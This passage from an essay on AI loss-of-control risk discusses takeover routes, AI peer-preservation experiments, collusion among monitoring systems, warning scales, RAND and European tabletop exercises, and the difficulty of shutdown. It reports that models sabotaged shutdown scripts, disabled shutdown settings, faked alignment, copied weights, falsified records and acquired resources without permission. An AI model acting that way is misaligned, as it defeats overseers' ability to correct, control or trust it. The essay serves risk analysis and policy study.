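Steckler's improbabilities multiply along each route, but an AI would need only one of the three routes to work. Suppose that each route has five independent steps and that every step succeeds with probability p. The chance that at least one route works is then

1 − (1 − p⁵)³

| Chance of each step | A single route works | At least one of three works |
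|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 9% |
| 65% | 12% | 31% |
| 80% | 33% | 70% |

These probabilities are invented, but they show why multiplication alone can't settle the dispute. Takeover goes from very unlikely to likely as the chance of each step rises from 50% to 80%, and nobody can estimate such steps to within 30 percentage points. The figures in the last column are also too high, because the routes are not independent. All three require the same motive, and a failed attempt at one would make people watch for the others.

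Each step could also become more likely while an agent waited. Cotra expects every country's armed forces to eventually rely completely on AI, since rival forces would be using it too. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, expects a similar but much slower change. In October 2025, he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that people still control most drones remotely. He thinks competition for speed will eventually end that human control, but that it will take decades for war to become too fast for people to keep up.

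Waiting would be risky for the agent, though. Developers replace their models every few months, so an agent with a ten-year plan would have to pass its aims on intact to a series of successors. People would also use those years to improve their tests and monitoring. Dependence on AI that grows without any agent planning it is more worrying, because replacing the model would not reduce it.

### Could robots replace the people an AI needs?

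Many of the obstacles Steckler describes are physical, so better robots would weaken them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, agrees that bodies and infrastructure would be the main bottleneck once data centres contained human-level AI. In an interview with Rodriguez, he predicted that the economy would then change rapidly and radically, removing that bottleneck.

Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, finds this implausible. A physicist and science fiction writer, Kaveh has always assumed that machines could become better than the best people at almost everything, but thinks it is a mistake to treat the world like a chessboard, where the cleverer player can be expected to win somehow. Moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time however clever the planner is, and someone would probably notice the preparations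 for a worldwide attack.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay that takes the danger of extinction seriously, also argues that people would see an AI building the infrastructure it needed to rule without them. The AI would need robots to run its power stations and make its chips, and people could attack this infrastructure before it was finished. In the essay's scenario, the AI therefore first takes over one country, governs it through human puppets, and then spends about a year building the robots.

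A year looks far too short for the chips, which the essay names as the main difficulty. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker, announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The most advanced factories also need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, each with more than 100,000 parts. Better AI could shorten design and planning, but it would have to do so at thousands of suppliers at once.

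A population of machines that could maintain itself is still a long way off. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since 2001, in a plant that can run for weeks with nobody on the floor. The International Federation of Robotics counted almost 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. But nearly all of them repeat a few movements in places that engineers have prepared for them, and people still supply the parts and repair the machines. Humanoid robots could in principle do a wider range of jobs. Their output is growing fast, but the research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 of them in 2025, fewer than the number of people who work at a single large car plant.

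Safety research for robots has barely begun. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting an organisation to test the safety of AI in physical machines, warn that systems with access to their own hardware might remove its safeguards or copy themselves. They also say researchers do not yet fully know which questions to ask.

The physical limits are a strong argument against human extinction by 2030, the claim Kaveh set out to dispute, but a much weaker one against lasting control. As the essay on robotic infrastructure points out, an AI could rule without robots if it kept people alive to do the work. An agent that gained its influence through institutions would already have people working for it, most of whom would think they were working for their employer.

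### Would AI systems check one another?

People may have to rely on some AI systems to monitor others, which works only if the monitors don't protect the systems they are checking. A 2026 experiment suggests that AI models sometimes do protect each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where another model faced shutdown. All eight acted to protect the other model in at least some cases. They put deliberate errors in their work, changed system settings to disable the shutdown, pretended to be aligned, or copied the other model's weights elsewhere. The rate of such behavior reached 99% in the most extreme condition.

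Nobody had asked the models to protect another model. They had only read about their past dealings with it, and they sometimes protected it even when it had been uncooperative. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, said the prompt did not mention "peer preservation", according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

The same article reports that, a month earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind had traced previous findings of blackmail and other resistance to shutdown largely to prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the assigned goal. That explanation doesn't obviously cover the new experiment, in which models acted against their assigned goal, but it shows how much such results can depend on how prompts are worded. Protecting another model also falls short of conspiring with it, which would require both models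 to keep to a plan even when either could gain by abandoning it.

Economists who study cartels have worked out when such plans last. Let C be what each partner gets in every round while the two collude, D what a partner gets in the round when it betrays the other, and P what it gets in each round after that. If δ is the weight each partner gives to the next round compared with this one, collusion pays when

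C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δP / (1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

Suppose each partner gets C = 3 per round by colluding, D = 5 in the round it betrays the other, and P = 1 per round after that. The partners will keep colluding if δ, the weight they give to the next round's payoff relative to the current one, is at least 0.5. If an outsider rewards betrayal so that D rises to 9, δ must be at least 0.75. This is why competition authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member who confesses. Replacing models often should also help, because each partner has less to lose by betraying the other if the partnership may end next month.

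It is uncertain how well methods for preventing collusion among people would work on AI. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) finds that researchers still lack a systematic understanding of how to adapt them. High stakes and clear mutual gains make collusion easier, and firms can collude without communicating, just by watching and matching each other's prices. Rewarding colluders for betraying each other also depends on the partners wanting different things. Two copies of one model with the same aim would gain nothing from betrayal, and it isn't clear what reward people could credibly promise to a model.

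Pessimists expect even systems with different aims to cooperate, because unless one system's gain is exactly the other's loss, both would rather divide power than let people switch them off. Cotra thinks that severely misaligned systems in the American and Chinese armed forces might act together against both governments for this reason, as they do in *AI 2027*. Optimists reply that each system would have to trust the other to keep the bargain, and that any method one system could use to verify another's intentions might also help people verify them. A system could also cooperate with people, who for now control the electricity supply.

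I find the optimists more convincing about present systems than about much more capable ones. A bank or ministry can gain some protection now by having a model from a different developer check its agent's work, especially if the checking model has a narrow task and no lasting role. But after the attack on Hugging Face, nobody should count on one copy of a model to report another.

### What would a warning look like?

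Intelligence agencies decide in advance which signs would point to a coming attack and then watch for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, applies this method to AI. It uses seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and a gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The warning level depends on how often and where these signs appear.

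| Level | Name | What observers would see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | None of the signs, even in research |
| 1 | Low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Several studies that agree on one sign, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3 | High | Consistent patterns across different real uses, or two signs in the same system |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
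| 5 | Emergency | Controls and corrections no longer work, and harm spreads on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say what the current level is. The hundreds of incidents that the Loss of Control Observatory has found in users' conversations seem to put it at Level 2 or higher. The attack on Hugging Face is much harder to classify. The agents showed three signs in one case by acquiring resources without permission, falsifying records and coordinating with each other in ways that escaped human control, and they harmed an outside company. That resembles Level 4, but it happened during a test, and signs that appear only in tests belong to Level 1. A scale meant to trigger a response needs a rule for tests that have effects in the real world, since several of the worst incidents of 2026 were such tests.

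The scale also has limits, which its designers admit. Loss of control could happen in a way that none of the seven signs covers. By Level 4, the systems involved may already be in use everywhere and act faster than people can respond. Past some point on the scale, nobody can return a system to a safe state without destroying something. The institute's working group expects loss of control to arrive gradually, as models gain influence in many small ways, so a government might spend a long time at the middle levels with no obvious moment to act.

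### What outsiders can see

Bollinger and colleagues asked how much of this people could detect from public sources, without help from AI companies or intelligence services. They listed 12 kinds of trace and rated each on how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal. Only two scored high on both: conversations that users publish, and work out of proportion to the task, where the agent did far more than asked or used very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose.

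Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable place to look is the traffic between agents and the companies that run frontier models for them. Each step of an advanced agent's reasoning needs a powerful computer, and a small number of cloud providers own most of those. Because these providers are not the organisations that currently watch for dangerous AI behaviour, Bollinger and colleagues want formal arrangements for sharing the data. They rate the chance of spotting an AI system that makes unexpected connections or copies itself to new servers as low for outsiders, but high if a regulator can demand the records.

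Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public sources alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most revealing records, such as internal logs, are private. Public evidence is better for showing trends and for persuading a regulator to demand those records. In an institution that has come to depend on its agent, the most useful evidence may be how the staff behave, such as whether they still question the agent's decisions.

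Any monitor would also raise many false alarms. Suppose one watches 10,000 agents in hospitals, banks and ministries, and ten of the agents have gone seriously wrong. If it catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 109 alarms, of which only nine will be real. Staff could investigate about 109 cases over a month, but that is far too many systems to shut down on suspicion in one afternoon.

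### RAND's Robot Insurgency

In 2025 the research organisation RAND had officials and experts play out such an emergency in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, in which the players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president. The exercise begins with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. The attack has killed twenty-six people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

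In all four runs, the players' decisions depended on who was responsible for the attack, which they couldn't determine in the first half. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for moves to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly prepare to fight China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess would have ruled out the right response.

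They were also unsure what they could switch off. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with the companies that owned them, or what a shutdown would do to the economy and to people who relied on those systems. In the second half, they had to guess at the aims of an agent that would not communicate.

Some measures seemed sensible whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. For the longer term, the players wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, backups for services such as finance and health care, and a way to communicate if the ordinary network could not be trusted. They also wanted to set up a channel to Beijing before any crisis. They disagreed about the public's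 role, as some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Many players said that an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread this far. This is weak evidence about the real world, because the designers had written the spread into the scenario. The game also could not test whether isolating a data centre would have worked. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation, and Smith and colleagues changed small details between runs. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and they made up the majority in three of the runs. The fourth run was made up only of current and former officials.

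A short game is a good way to learn which questions people ask first and which ones they can't answer. Every group wanted to shut down infected machines and doubted that the government could. The designers had told players to assume that vulnerabilities were much the same as today's, so the game's setup doesn't explain that doubt.

### Exercises in Europe

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a related problem. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a state-funded developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download, so the government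 could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

The officials in this scenario faced difficulties that a rogue AI agent would also cause. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They had no independent way to judge the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against that developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. However, nobody in the scenario had lost control of an AI agent, so it doesn't show how to stop one.

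The participants wanted thresholds to be agreed in advance and wanted to have their own technical experts. A scale like the Institute for Security and Technology's could provide the thresholds if each level were tied to a decision. Shamir and colleagues add that governments could use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. This would be easy to do because ministries are already buying these systems.

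### Why shutdown gets harder

A large institution can shut down all its computer systems in an emergency, as Ireland's health service did on 14 May 2021. It had discovered that criminals had encrypted part of its network, and it wanted to stop the damage spreading. Staff went back to pen and paper, and hospitals cancelled many appointments. The attackers handed over the decryption key within a week, but according to a review by the consultancy PwC, it took until September to get nearly all the applications working again.

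The Irish managers had two advantages that managers facing an AI agent might lack. They knew they were under attack, and their staff could still do the work by hand. After an agent had scheduled operations, ordered drugs and assigned nurses for five years, few staff would remember how to do those jobs. The hospital would also have adapted its records and routines to the agent. Switching it off would mean rebuilding the organisation while patients waited, and each year of reliance would make the rebuilding slower.

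A power grid allows less delay. If an AI system balanced supply and demand, operators would need a backup that could take over within seconds. Restarting a grid after a complete collapse is slow, because most power stations need outside electricity before they can produce any. Engineers prepare for this by keeping some stations that can start without it. They would also have to keep a simpler control system running alongside the AI and test it regularly, which would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong.

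The participants in Robot Insurgency found that ownership was a problem too. Private companies make and run most of the machines that a government might want to stop, and many come from abroad. Some participants thought that reliable off switches would have to be built into the hardware, because software might be compromised too. Others worried about security and civil rights if millions of products contained a switch that the government could use.

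The AI system might also interfere with attempts to shut it down. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe early tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged, in 79 of 100 experiments, a script that was about to shut it down. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it in every model. The models were trying to finish a task and had access to the script, so the off switch should be somewhere the agent can't reach.

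Armies have the hardest choice, because an enemy can take advantage while their systems are off. A hospital that switches off its agent can send patients elsewhere, but a country that switches off its air defences during a war may be attacked within hours. Two rivals might both distrust their systems but keep them running because each is afraid to stop first. The channel to Beijing that RAND's players asked for would let both sides try to stop together, though each would still want proof that the other had stopped.
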